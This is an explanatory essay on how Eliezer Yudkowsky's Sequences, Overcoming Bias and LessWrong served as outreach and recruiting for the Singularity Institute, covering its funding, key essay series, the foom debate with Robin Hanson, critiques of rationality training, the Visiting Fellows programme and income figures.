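# Eliezer Yudkowsky's Sequences and LessWrong as Outreach for the Singularity Institute

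## Why an AI nonprofit began teaching people to reason

The Sequences are several hundred essays, most of them about human reasoning, that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, published almost daily between 2006 and 2009. Most first appeared on Overcoming Bias, a group blog where the economist Robin Hanson was the other main writer. In February 2009 Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, a community blog and forum, and seeded it with his old posts. People there use "rationality" to mean forming accurate beliefs and choosing actions that achieve one's aims, and many of the essays teach this without mentioning AI. But Yudkowsky worked for an AI charity throughout, and he has said he took up teaching because years of work for the charity had stalled.

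The charity was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), which renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded it on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. On its tax filings, the institute gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's word for advanced AI that reliably benefits humanity. The "singularity" in the name was the creation of an intelligence greater than any human's, which he expected to come from a program that could redesign itself.

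### Asking directly

Yudkowsky's first plan for outreach was simply to put his case to the right people. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) set 2010 as the target date for a self-improving AI but said 2005 would be better, because he feared that destructive nanotechnology might arrive first. He wanted to present the full case to "Internet tycoons and programmers" and a milder version to other technophiles, such as science-fiction fans and *Wired* readers. He hoped that Silicon Valley millionaires would eventually supply most of the money.

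The people he reached were mostly on small mailing lists for transhumanists, who hope to use technology to exceed human biological limits. One was his own list, begun in March 1999. According to *LIST: Singularitarians*, membership was open to people with "time, brains, influence, or money". In *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!*, Yudkowsky (2001) told another list, the Extropians, that the institute could now take tax-deductible donations. In October 2002, *Major site upgrade at singinst.org* (Yudkowsky, 2002) announced new web pages, including "Why Work Toward the Singularity" and "Why Small Donations Matter".

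Five weeks later the institute lost its main backers. Brian Atkins wrote that he and Sabine could no longer afford to support it from their personal finances. They had been funding Yudkowsky's research fellowship, which provided $24,000 a year and rent-free housing on land they owned. In *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, Yudkowsky (2002) wrote that another donor had covered four months. After that he would live on savings, and then look for a job that left him some energy for the work, though he said he would count that as failure. He thought most large foundations were too narrow or too slow, and that the money would most likely come from individuals.

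The institute's donations came in small amounts. In *The SIAI Voice*, the first bulletin from the institute's new executive director, Emerson (2004) thanked the donors of March and April by name. One had given $7,000, one $1,200 and two $200 each, and five people gave between $10 and $150 a month. The total for the two months was a little over $9,000. The team that was going to build the AI had two confirmed members, one of them Yudkowsky, and Emerson called the search for developers a top priority.

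So Yudkowsky had reason to speak later of "years of bogging down". But the direct appeal for money had begun to work before the daily essays existed. The investor Peter Thiel matched $100,000 of donations to the institute in the winter of 2005–06, according to Timelines, and Overcoming Bias did not start until the following November. The case that direct appeals had failed is therefore stronger for recruiting people than for raising money.

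### A change of mind, and a book for programmers

*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes another trouble in late 2002, besides money. Yudkowsky looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and realised that, so far as they were coherent at all, they would have ended in catastrophe. He had never been close to running any code, but he had fully intended to, and he had built careful arguments for going ahead at full speed and tolerating the risk of a basic mistake. He wrote that for six years he had not been updating, or letting what he learned change his plans. Now he had to say that he was not ready to write code, in a field where people who said so lost most of their standing. He closed the essay by dating the start of "my training as a rationalist" to this moment.

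Yudkowsky attributed his error to faulty reasoning rather than a lack of intelligence. He thought he had talked himself into disregarding a danger that had never felt real to him. If AI projects go wrong this way, a team needs people who can catch themselves doing it, as well as programming skill. Yudkowsky did not make this argument in the essay, but it fits what he did next.

On 30 April 2003, Yudkowsky posted an update on the institute to SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent AI and other far-reaching technologies. He wrote that the institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers". According to Timelines, he also hoped to write "a book on the underlying theory and specific human practice of rationality" to attract the attention of those programmers, though Timelines paraphrases this purpose rather than quoting it. Timelines adds that the book "presumably became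 the Sequences".

This is the best evidence that Yudkowsky had the recruiting motive before he wrote the essays, and did not invent it afterwards to make years of blogging look like strategy. But the evidence is quite narrow. In 2003 he wanted a few programmers of very rare ability, and a book can attract such people without changing them, because those who already think that way enjoy it and get in touch. He also kept up the direct approach, and the institute was still openly advertising for AI developers a year later. The first posts on Overcoming Bias came three and a half years after the SL4 post.

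### The argument as he gave it in 2009 and 2011

Yudkowsky explained his motives more fully in *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes*, which he published on LessWrong in 2009, when the main run of essays was finished or nearly so. He wrote that people need to be a little more rational than usual to see the point of supporting many causes. He considered his own institute an extreme case, and said he had finally "explicitly recursed on the job of creating rationalists". (In programming, to recurse is to set a task aside until a smaller one inside it is done.) The original passage named the Singularity Institute, but the copy on the website Read the Sequences uses "Machine Intelligence Research Institute", a name the institute adopted in 2013.

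In 2011 Yudkowsky told the mathematician John Baez that he had spent a few years failing to get other people involved, and had then gone back to explain the basics they needed to follow the advanced arguments.

He never numbered his premises, but the two statements together come to something like this:

1. The case for working on AI risk, the danger that AI more capable than people causes a catastrophe or human extinction, runs against ordinary intuition.
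2. The errors behind that intuition are known, and people can learn about them.
3. People who learn to correct the errors will more often follow the argument to its conclusion.
4. Enough of them will then help the institute to repay the effort of teaching, even though most will go to other causes.

Yudkowsky named two of the errors when talking to Baez. One is scope insensitivity, the tendency to value saving many about as much as saving few. The standard illustration is a survey from the early 1990s by the economist William Desvousges and colleagues, who asked three groups what they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The groups told that the money would save 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 birds gave average answers of about $80, $78 and $88.

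That is 4 cents per bird in the smallest case and less than a twentieth of a cent in the largest. The offer rose by a tenth when the number of birds rose a hundredfold. Anyone who thought $80 was fair for 2,000 birds and cared about each bird equally should have offered $8,000 for 200,000. Few people could afford that, and the survey involved no real money, so the exact sums shouldn't be given too much weight, but the offers still barely changed. The usual explanation is that people picture a single oiled bird and base their offer on how that image makes them feel.

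Valuing something by the feeling it gives is close to the other error Yudkowsky named, the affect heuristic, which is judging a thing's risks and benefits by how it makes one feel. He joked to Baez that saving the world through AI research cannot compete with the "Society for Treating Rare Diseases in Cute Kittens" until the audience knows about such errors.

An invented example illustrates his point. Suppose that $10,000 given to a children's hospital will certainly save ten children, while the same amount spent on AI research lowers the chance of human extinction by one in ten million. Yudkowsky put the number of people at stake at six billion in 2008, so the research would save 600 lives on average, and a donor who simply multiplies will choose it because it saves sixty times as many. Another donor's concern for people might grow as the survey respondents' concern for birds did, by a tenth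 for every hundredfold rise in numbers. That donor will feel that six billion deaths are only about one and a half times as bad as ten. A one-in-ten-million reduction in the chance of those deaths will then seem worth almost nothing compared with saving ten identifiable children.

The example also relies on marginal expected utility, a third idea he mentioned to Baez. The donor has to compare how much good the next $10,000 would do for each cause, weighted by probability, rather than how important each cause is as a whole. A neglected cause tends to look better than a famous one by that measure.

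### Does better reasoning lead to AI risk?

The weak point is the claim that people who shed these errors will accept the argument, because they will do so only if it is right. If the probability in the example were one in a billion instead of one in ten million, the research would save six lives on average, while the hospital would save ten. If the research hastened a dangerous AI, it would cause deaths. A donor who overcomes scope insensitivity will know to multiply the probability by the number of lives at stake, but that doesn't help the donor estimate the probability, on which the answer depends.

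Readers saw this at the time. In the comments under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, one compared the institute's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to be a Christian. Another replied that if an AI catastrophe were improbable enough, one could neglect it in favour of risks that are easier to quantify, such as asteroids. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who co-founded DeepMind two years later, took the danger seriously but thought poorly of the plan. He argued that the AI that mattered would be the first powerful one, and that a small group attempting a harder version of the problem was unlikely to finish first. Hanson, who knew the psychology of bias as well as anyone on the blog, disagreed with Yudkowsky about AI for his own reasons. They all seem to have had the skills that the essays were teaching.

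There is also the matter of who designs the course. Yudkowsky had been committed to Friendly AI for years before he wrote the first lesson, and a teacher in that position will naturally dwell on the errors that, as he sees it, keep people from agreeing with him. Scope insensitivity is a real error, but lessons about it favour causes with enormous stakes. A course that spent as long on how often clever chains of argument about the future turn out wrong would push the other way. (Yudkowsky's own story of 1997 to 2002 would make a good text for it.)

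Even a perfectly fair course might appear to work when it hadn't. People who read several hundred of Yudkowsky's essays are not a random sample, because those who find his conclusions silly mostly stop. If the remaining readers agree with him about AI, that may be a selection effect, a result of who was drawn in rather than what they learned. To tell the difference, one would want to know what readers believed before they started, and Yudkowsky offered no such evidence in 2009 or 2011. For some purposes the institute may not have minded. *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, a later LessWrong post, contains a frank plan for a filter: find people with the necessary mathematical ability, train them in AI risk and rationality, and concentrate on the few who become deeply committed. A method that mainly finds such people may be enough for an institute that needs ten researchers, but it is a poorer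 basis for saying that rationality leads people to concern about AI risk.

In the 2009 essay, Yudkowsky replied that the skills are general. They would serve atheists and campaigners for legal marijuana as well as his own institute, and he expected many of the people he taught to work on something else. "You can't capture all the value you create," he wrote. He proposed that the causes share the work of teaching, and that each avoid claiming to be the best cause while doing it. A group that refused to mention the others could lose its own mention in the shared material. He was arguing, in effect, that he could not be recruiting by stealth if he was also training his rivals' supporters.

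That is a blunt paraphrase of his reply, which fairly answers a charge of indoctrination. The reply gives less support to the claim that his own cause would gain, because the more general the skills are, the less reason there is to expect them to lead people to AI risk in particular.

In the same 2009 essay, Yudkowsky advised people to work around scope insensitivity, which is in tension with what he told Baez in 2011 about teaching an audience to see past it. He wrote that an incoming president of "a certain organization" (presumably Michael Vassar, who had announced himself as the institute's president that February) had pointed out that "This is the best thing you can do" had not worked well as a message. The X Prize Foundation, which runs prize competitions for new technology, had done far better by offering rich people a cool thing to do. Yudkowsky agreed, arguing that because the human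 brain can't grasp large stakes, rationalist projects should present themselves as cool in nearly all settings and leave claims of top priority to a specialised forum. Both positions could make sense if only a few readers ever learn thoroughly to see past scope insensitivity, but then the whole plan depends on those few.

He never said how many would be enough. The work took mostly his own time, which was a large commitment for a small institute with one well-known researcher. In February 2011 the institute told GiveWell (2011), a charity evaluator, that he was writing two books on rationality. The hope of 2003 persisted that year. In a comment under *Q&A with new Executive Director of Singularity Institute*, someone close to the institute listed "success with the rationality book" among the things that might greatly improve recruiting. Yudkowsky told Baez that the institute had grown faster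 and attracted more interesting people since he began explaining the basics.

### What readers guessed in 2008

Between the SL4 post of 2003 and the essay of 2009, some readers of Overcoming Bias tried to work out what the blog was for. In the autumn of 2008, a commenter called Dynamically Linked found a message from December 2002 in which Yudkowsky said he would like research organisations to work on enhancing human intelligence, but that humanity was not paying enough attention to support it. The commenter concluded that "this blog is his human enhancement project!" Another reader replied that he had suggested something similar six weeks earlier and that Yudkowsky had denied it.

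That would put the denial in about mid-August 2008. The reader gave neither a link nor the wording, so his memory is the only evidence for it. Even if the reader remembered correctly, Yudkowsky was denying that the blog was a project to make people smarter, perhaps as an alternative to building AI. That could have been true even if he hoped the blog would find him colleagues.

His own comment in that thread comes closer to an answer. He wrote that his past failures had led him to spend a great deal of time on better theories of Friendly AI and, more recently, on "preparing for the possibility that someone else may have to take over from me", though he did not mention the blog. A few months later, under his post *What I Think, If Not Why*, a critic complained of no visible progress on Friendly AI since 2004, and someone replied that Overcoming Bias was getting over a quarter of a million page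 views a month. Another commenter assumed that Yudkowsky wanted to inspire the next generation of researchers and suggested that he try fiction.

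## The daily essays at Overcoming Bias, 2006–2009

Hanson, Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others launched Overcoming Bias in November 2006 as a public forum of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, according to *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), a notice from the blog's first month. The blog did not look like part of an AI charity. Its theme was how to move beliefs closer to reality. Bostrom directed the institute, and Hanson was a research associate there until it closed in 2024, according to George Mason University's *Robin D. Hanson*. The blog's two main writers were among a few dozen authors, according to its own history.

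In *Overcoming Bias After One Year* (2007), Hanson counted half a million visits, over twelve thousand comments and a little more than two posts a day. But he had hoped for more of a conversation, and he wasn't sure that anyone would build on ideas published this way. He cut his own posts from six a week to three and expected Yudkowsky to go on posting daily, "at least for a while". At those rates, Yudkowsky would write about 70 percent of their combined posts.

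### A post a day

Yudkowsky wrote daily partly to learn to write faster. In *Why I'm Blooking* (2007), he explained that a single paper took him four months of full-time work, though he could write emails about as fast as he could type. He suspected that he spent the time rereading and adjusting what he had already written. In August 2007 he set himself a goal of one post a day and tried to finish each in one to three hours. He intended the posts as raw material for a book (a "blook" is a book made from blog posts) but did not promise that the book would appear. He kept posting daily while preparing two talks for that September's Singularity Summit, losing sleep and skipping exercise to do so.

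A count of the titles in LessWrong Wiki's *All Articles* and its companion lists shows 7 posts by Yudkowsky in 2006, 201 in 2007, about 392 in 2008 and about 134 in the first four months of 2009. The total of about 730 includes collections of quotations, meetup notices and his first posts on LessWrong, so MIRI's (2015) description of "several hundred essays" was reasonable. Yudkowsky dated the end of the daily posts to April 2009 in his closing post and to May on his website.

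### One step at a time

In October 2007 Yudkowsky published *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*, which comes close to stating his method. An inferential distance is the number of steps between what a listener already accepts and what a speaker wants to show. Yudkowsky argued that people expect this distance to be short because for most of human history everyone in a band knew roughly the same things. A speaker who is ten steps ahead and explains only the last one will seem mad or arrogant, even if all ten steps are correct. The remedy is to start from something the audience already believes and add one step at a time.

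A daily blog suits this well. Each post could teach one idea and link back to the posts it relied on. Yudkowsky, in *Overcoming Bias*, a page on his own website, called the material "heavily interdependent", suggested reading it in chronological order and offered a graph of which posts depended on which. About half of the essays ended up in named series, according to the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research that keeps the old index. Four of the series had the status of "core sequences":

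- *Map and Territory* teaches that a belief is like a map, which is only worth trusting if whatever produced it would have produced a different map for a different territory.
- *Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions* teaches that a real explanation rules some outcomes out, and that words such as "emergence" often name a puzzle without explaining it.
- *How to Actually Change Your Mind*, much the longest of the four, covers the ways in which politics, group loyalty and clever excuses keep people attached to beliefs after the evidence has turned.
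- *Reductionism* teaches that complicated things are made of simpler parts and remain real once someone has explained them, and that some philosophical puzzles are best approached by asking how a brain comes to find them puzzling.

A reader could accept all four and have no opinion about AI. They helped the institute indirectly. For example, someone who has learned to distrust the word "emergence" will be less satisfied with the claim that good behaviour will simply emerge in a machine once it is intelligent enough.

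### From taste buds to AI risk

Other posts did lead towards AI, sometimes indirectly. One line of argument begins with *An Alien God*, a post on evolution that Yudkowsky published in November 2007. Evolution is only the process by which a gene becomes more common if its effects lead to more copies of it. Fox genes that build good hunters spread among foxes while rabbit genes that build good escapers spread among rabbits, so nature looks like the work of opposing designers. An Ichneumon wasp could anaesthetise the caterpillar its larvae eat alive with almost no effort, but sparing the caterpillar pain doesn't help a gene spread. The human retina is back to front, and evolution can't turn it round, because an animal with a half-finished redesign would be blind. So a process with no mind, foresight or concern for anyone can produce very intricate things.

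In *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, published later that month, Yudkowsky added that the products of such a process need not pursue what it selected for. The title comes from a sentence by psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. Human taste buds evolved when sugar and fat were scarce and people who liked those foods left more descendants. People still like them now that ice cream is cheap and overeating is harmful. Someone deliberately trying to spread their genes would eat a cookie only if they were starving.

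In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky asked why evolution didn't give people the goal of spreading their genes. That goal looks like an obvious improvement, since people who had it would have no interest in sex with birth control and would give up sweets as soon as sweets became dangerous. His answer was that a mind able to reason from "spread these genes" to what to have for lunch is very hard to build, and natural selection can only work with consequences that have actually happened. Selection instead gave people many separate desires, such as those for food, sex, company and play, each of which had tended to go with having descendants. People now want those things for their own sake. Human values are therefore many, and they come from one particular history that a machine would not share.

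Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, from the same month, describes an imaginary machine, the Outcome Pump, which makes whatever its user specifies more likely to happen. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building, and the user asks for her to be far from the centre of it. The gas main explodes and throws her body clear. The user could add that she must be alive, but then she might come out with terrible injuries, and each further correction could leave out something else. The wish to save her depends on most of what the user cares about, and a powerful device that works from a short description will sacrifice whatever the description omits.

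Yudkowsky drew the conclusion in *Value is Fragile* on 29 January 2009, more than 400 posts later. He argued that a future shaped by a mind without a detailed inheritance of human values would contain almost nothing worth having. In one of his examples, a mind with every human value except boredom might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever. Intelligence would not supply the missing value, just as it does not make people want to spread their genes as widely as possible. People would therefore have to get an AI's values right in some detail before building one more powerful than themselves.

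The early steps are the strongest. The account of natural selection is textbook biology, and the taste-bud example relies very little on the more contested parts of evolutionary psychology. The account of why people have so many desires is a conjecture, though a sensible one.

A critic would probably start by objecting that the Outcome Pump has no information about what its user means, whereas an AI might learn what people want from many examples rather than from one sentence. Language models, which learn from human writing, already fill in much of what a request leaves unsaid. Yudkowsky could answer that understanding a purpose is different from sharing it. People understand what sex is "for" in evolutionary terms and use contraception anyway. That is a good answer if training an AI is enough like natural selection, but facts about evolved organisms such as wasps can't settle whether it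 is.

The last step is the most disputable. Yudkowsky's examples delete a value entirely, while a real attempt to teach an AI might get all the values roughly right but weight some badly. A world with somewhat too much comfort and somewhat too little adventure would be disappointing but not catastrophic. He allowed that some values could be lost without destroying everything and claimed only that more than one could not, which is a weaker claim than the title suggests.

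The serial format also makes it harder to judge the argument as a whole, since a reader who agrees with one post in November 2007 and another in January 2009 is unlikely to calculate their combined probability. Suppose a reader finds each of the five steps 80 percent likely, and the conclusion needs all of them. If the steps are independent, the conclusion is only about 33 percent likely (0.8 multiplied by itself five times). Yudkowsky taught this principle himself in *Burdensome Details*, a September 2007 post explaining that each detail added to a story makes it less probable even as it makes it more convincing. This calculation underestimates the probability of his conclusion, however, because the last two steps could be true even if he were wrong about why people like ice cream.

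### The argument with Hanson

None of these posts shows that an AI would ever be able to shape the future. Yudkowsky had to argue for that separately, and he did so publicly. In September and October 2008 he published fourteen posts, later grouped as *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, in which he used his own past as a case study in bad reasoning. As a young man he had expected any sufficiently intelligent machine to work out for itself what was right. One of the posts, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, is about the AI designs he abandoned in 2002. By that autumn, regular readers almost certainly knew what Yudkowsky did for a living and why.

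The debate with Hanson followed in November and December. He and Yudkowsky argued about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself so fast that it left everyone else behind, an event both called "foom". They later collected the debate in a book, with guest posts by James Miller and Carl Shulman. The LessWrong Wiki lists 24 of Yudkowsky's posts as part of the debate.

Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to redesign itself could become far more intelligent within weeks or even hours, because it would use each improvement to look for the next. People have improved their tools and institutions for millennia, but with much the same brains. He compared the AI's growth to the chain reaction in the first nuclear reactor, which would die out or grow depending on whether each fission set off, on average, slightly less or slightly more than one further fission. If an improvement of size 1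 leads to another of size *k*, then one of size *k*², and so on, the total improvement is 1/(1 − *k*) when *k* is below 1. The total is twice the first improvement if *k* is 0.5 and ten times the first if *k* is 0.9. If *k* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and growth continues until something external stops it.

Hanson agreed that growth could speed up enormously. By his estimates, the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, about every thousand years among farmers and every fifteen years after the Industrial Revolution, and he thought machines could bring another such jump. But he disputed that it would happen inside one project. Innovations leak, firms buy from one another, and most of what makes any one group more productive comes from other people's work. So *k* in the sum might be high for the whole world but very low for a single machine in a basement.

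His view had not changed years later. In a passage quoted in RationalWiki's article *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he granted that machines will probably become better than people at nearly every mental task. But he did not accept that a single machine, built with a tiny fraction of the world's resources, would go in a few weeks from losing to one human to taking over the world. "This degree of unevenness seems implausibly extreme," he wrote. The two men had debated the question again in person in 2011, also without agreeing.

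Hanson's disagreement is awkward for the idea that better reasoning leads people to Yudkowsky's conclusion. Hanson had helped found the blog, knew the research on bias as well as Yudkowsky did, and had read the argument at greater length than almost anyone, so ignorance of scope insensitivity can't explain why he disagreed. Both men also knew a theorem by the economist Robert Aumann, which Yudkowsky had discussed in the blog's first weeks. It shows that two perfectly rational people who start from the same probabilities cannot go on disagreeing once their opinions are common knowledge. Neither man thought himself perfectly rational, but the blog existed to bring people nearer to that ideal, and its two main writers still disagreed about as much at the end as they had at the start.

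Hanson was only one person, and Yudkowsky needed only that better reasoners would agree with him more often. But Hanson's case suggests what the training could and couldn't do. The two disagreed mainly about which part of the past was the better guide, the growth of economies or the sudden success of the human brain. A reader could know every bias in the essays and still need other grounds for choosing between the two. Hanson took the question seriously enough to argue about it for weeks, so perhaps the skills taught on the blog do lead people to consider AI risk, but the institute also needed them to give it time and money.

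### Did the essays make anyone more capable?

Some readers came to doubt that the essays improved people's lives or decisions at all. In April 2009 Scott Alexander, then posting on LessWrong as Yvain, published *Extreme Rationality*. The phrase referred to techniques beyond those an intelligent person with some knowledge of science would use anyway. He said Overcoming Bias had clarified his thinking about philosophy many times, but he could think of almost no practical benefits from these techniques, such as money, status or scientific discoveries.

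Alexander admitted that his evidence was thin, but most of it suggested that the techniques had little practical benefit. Another user had invited readers to list what the techniques had done for them, and only a handful replied, when the placebo effect alone should have produced more. Alfred Korzybski, who founded a programme for clearer thinking called General Semantics between the world wars, had many devoted students but no unusual number of geniuses among them. Alexander guessed that the correlation between extreme rationality and success was nearer to 0.1 than to 1. At 0.1, differences in rationality would account for one percent of the variation in success.

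He suggested some reasons for this. Knowing the best decision is of little use to someone without the willpower to carry it out, and most people already reason quite well about their own work, even if they reason badly about politics. People can also be skilled without using explicit methods, as good pool players are without solving equations. He also counted his conscious decisions for a few days and found that he hardly ever used the special techniques and didn't reliably follow them when he did.

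Yudkowsky replied within days in *That crisis thing seems pretty useful* (2009). He offered his "Crisis of Faith", a set of techniques for spending an hour or so seriously reconsidering a belief one is attached to, as the best case he could make for real-world uses of his essays. He thought a person might need the full procedure only once or twice every year or two. Alexander answered that it could help by getting people to rethink practical matters they would otherwise have left alone, which he thought unlikely, or by giving better answers than simply thinking hard, which he thought fairly likely. Either way, people would also have to act on the result. One commenter knew of somebody who had changed his mind about something important this way. The commenter had also tried the technique, dividing it into five steps, but had not reached the fifth, the crisis of faith itself.

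A further reply by Yudkowsky in the comments under Alexander's post bears more directly on the institute's plans. He wrote that he had developed the techniques while working on AI, not for everyday life, and that anyone who attacked a similar problem would find far more of them useful. This is quite plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with his argument from the same spring that atheists and marijuana campaigners should share the cost of teaching them.

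Years later, a reader who had followed Yudkowsky since Overcoming Bias wrote a history of the movement. Much like Alexander, the reader concluded that the essays had not made people noticeably more successful, and that some of the psychology of the period had not held up when other researchers repeated the experiments. The failures included priming studies, including one that found people walk more slowly after reading words associated with old age. The reader still admired several of the sequences and thought that knowing about ordinary biases could help.

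Neither Alexander nor Yudkowsky cited a controlled study in 2009. A fair test would take people who wanted to read the essays, randomly choose half to wait a year, and then compare the two groups on questions with known answers. Alexander called his own count of decisions "terribly controlled". Yudkowsky's first post, in 2006, was partly about how hard it is to verify that anyone has become more rational, and he returned to the problem in several posts in the spring of 2009.

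Alexander's complaint is a weaker objection to the recruiting plan than it might seem, because the institute needed its readers to judge an unusual argument correctly, not to become rich. That skill is closer to the clarity he said he had gained. But it is harder to check than money or discoveries. Without a measure like those, the most visible sign that the essays had improved a reader's judgement was that the reader now agreed with Yudkowsky.

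Yudkowsky proposed a different measure when he stopped the daily essays. In *The End of Sequences* (2009), he wrote that others could replace him more easily as a teacher of rationality than in his other work, and confessed "once again" to "ulterior motives". He hoped that readers would help whatever cause they liked and mention where they had learned to think. Some of the people they met would then read the essays and eventually give skilled work to the Singularity Institute. He asked whether this openness to other causes was a pretence. He answered that he had gambled only on the share of the effort that would reach his own cause, but had honoured the pretence faithfully because his cause needed it too.

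Yudkowsky advised anyone who meant to help a cause someday to do so immediately, even with a tiny amount. In his experience with charities, people who gave last year give again, while people who plan to give next year are still planning to a year later. He wrote that he had staked the twenty-one months on "your active response, not your passive possession of truth", and he counted as a loss any reader who came away with better beliefs about everything but did nothing.

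## LessWrong as a source of staff and donors

Four weeks before LessWrong opened, Yudkowsky told Overcoming Bias readers about it, promising a sister site where anyone could post, readers would vote on the posts, and the editors would promote the best ones to Overcoming Bias. Some readers expected the quality to fall, and one asked how he planned to avoid "the downward drag of democracy". Yudkowsky also used the notice to advertise the Singularity Institute. In a postscript, he said that Michael Vassar, its incoming president, would be in the San Francisco Bay Area for only a couple more days, and suggested that anyone there who seriously wanted to get involved talk to Vassar or to him.

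The site ran on code adapted from Reddit. Under rules that LessWrong later published, a vote on a comment changed its author's score, or "karma", by one point, and a vote on a main post changed it by ten. Members needed 20 points to publish on the main page. The site hid comments that had fallen to −3 from most readers unless they chose to see them. Readers now wrote at length in public, so the institute's staff could see who reasoned well, which Yudkowsky's own essays could not show them.

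The institute's role in running LessWrong is less clear than its later fundraising suggests. The site described itself as sponsored by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and hosted by a software company, Trike Apps. In December 2012 the Singularity Institute told donors that it maintained LessWrong with Trike's help, and that its salaried staff wrote much of the core content. Those salaries were probably the institute's largest contribution to the site.

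### Two months without AI

According to LessWrong Wiki's *Topic that must not be named*, Yudkowsky banned discussion of the singularity and artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most things a person can) on LessWrong until the end of April 2009. The ban covered the institute's main subject and lasted for the site's first two months or so. Members joked about the "Topics that Must Not be Named" and extended the joke to the institute.

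He had announced the ban on 9 February, on Overcoming Bias, because that blog had spent the previous couple of months on the singularity and neglected rationality. The new site's About page said the rule would prevent "topic drift" while the community established itself. Members took the rule seriously. When someone brought up AI in a poll about unusual beliefs, another member replied that the subject would have to wait until May.

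The ban on discussing the singularity fits Yudkowsky's plan to teach general skills first. The first members needed other things to talk about, and someone with no interest in the singularity could feel welcome. GreaterWrong, another website for reading LessWrong, lists 414 comments under his 25 February post inviting readers to tell their "rationalist origin story". But the ban hid very little, since the old essays, including the debate with Hanson, were on the new site from the start. It ended just before the institute invited a group of members to spend the summer with it.

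### Getting rationalists to act together

Yudkowsky saved one last series, *The Craft and the Community*, for the new site and published it in March and April 2009. It is about why people who pride themselves on thinking for themselves are so bad at working as a group.

In one of the posts, *Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate*, he compared two fundraising appeals. At his childhood synagogue, members called out their pledges from their seats. Years later he ran an online appeal for a nonprofit he did not name (the ban was still in force), to an audience of programmers, atheists and science-fiction fans. People who decided not to give explained why in public, while the donors mostly kept quiet. Anyone following the discussion would have thought hardly anybody supported the appeal. Yudkowsky wanted his readers to be as willing to voice agreement as disagreement, and to speak up when they had given.

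The post *Your Price for Joining* argued that independent-minded people stay out of worthwhile projects because of flaws that are small compared with the good they could do by joining. Another post, *Money: The Unit of Caring*, argued that a lawyer who volunteers for an hour at a soup kitchen would usually help more by working the extra hour and donating the pay.

This advice was convenient for an institute short of money and staff, though it would serve any cause equally well. But it makes people more cooperative whether or not the project deserves their help. A group that learns to announce its agreement also puts pressure on people who are still undecided.

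Readers took the advice. Brandon Reinhart's *SIAI* (2011), a review of the institute's tax filings by a LessWrong member, cited the synagogue post and urged donors to "stand up and be counted". During the December 2012 fundraiser, members posted their gifts, from $40 to $1,000 a month, and others upvoted the comments. One member wondered whether this was just a way to collect karma. Another answered that the comments had led them to give, and to give more, and added, "Social proof is very powerful." That was probably true, but a course on bias also teaches people to watch for the habit of following others' example.

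### From reader to fellow

In the summer of 2009 the institute brought fifteen LessWrong members to a house in Santa Clara, California. That December it began taking Visiting Fellows year-round. Anna Salamon's *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* (2009) offered room, board and, if necessary, airfare, but no other pay. Fellows could work on decision theory, write academic papers about AI risk, make popular videos or improve the LessWrong wiki. Salamon, who worked for the institute, wanted capable people who seriously aspired to rationality and cared about reducing existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Mathematical brilliance, management experience, legal training and extraversion were bonuses. She later reported in the comments that nineteen people had emailed her.

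In its page of accomplishments for 2009, quoted in Timelines, the institute called LessWrong "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" and said that many Visiting Fellows had first discovered the institute there, but it didn't say how many. The site was about four months old when the first summer began, so the institute may have been counting people who already knew Yudkowsky's essays from Overcoming Bias.

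Two participants from that summer described their experience in comments on Salamon's post. One, a software developer from Sweden, spent five weeks of holiday at the house working on papers and a forecasting website. He had worried that he wasn't talented enough, and he most regretted having "kept lurking for so long" before getting in touch. By December he was back and seemed to have found a programming job nearby. He planned to donate some of his pay and help with projects. The other had also doubted that they could contribute, and had returned as a volunteer to write academic papers.

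Others joined the staff. Peter de Blanc was a Visiting Fellow in 2009, when he wrote a paper on expected utility for the institute, and by February 2011 he was a research fellow there. Luke Muehlhauser, who had been writing for LessWrong, became an intern in April 2011 and executive director that November, according to Timelines. De Blanc's path shows that the fellowship could lead to a job, but not that LessWrong first brought him to the institute. Muehlhauser's is stronger evidence that LessWrong was a source of staff, because he was part of its community before he joined the institute.

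The programme was expensive for such a small charity. In February 2011 the institute told GiveWell that the programme cost about $15,000 a month and had "almost paid for itself in terms of donations". At that rate, a full year would cost $180,000, nearly a quarter of what donors gave the institute in 2010. Fellows and their friends may have given that much, but the institute did not say how much each donor gave. The institute ended the programme in its existing form that March and planned a "Rationality Bootcamp" for the summer.

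The outreach also took time away from research. A commenter answering the question *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor associated with SIAI?* wrote that Yudkowsky had done a disproportionate share of the institute's technical work, but that the blogs and his book had taken up much of his time for several years, partly because he hoped to recruit a larger team.

LessWrong supplied applicants, but the institute's invitation also became friendlier in 2009, which may explain why more of them applied. Several people commenting on Salamon's call said that an older recruiting page, written by Yudkowsky in about 2002, had put them off by giving the impression that the institute wanted only donors and genius programmers. Yudkowsky replied that the page was about the final programming team and needed updating. He added that Salamon, Vassar and their circle were "more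 effective cooperators than I am", able to work with a much wider range of people. A former fellow wrote that Yudkowsky had nothing to do with running the programme.

### Where the money came from

The institute's income rose after LessWrong opened. The 2009 figure in this table is the gross receipts the institute reported to GiveWell, and the other figures come from the tax filings in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*.

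| Year | Total income | Contributions |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $631,794 | not available |
| 2010 | $914,898 | $756,002 |
| 2011 | $946,356 | $664,211 |
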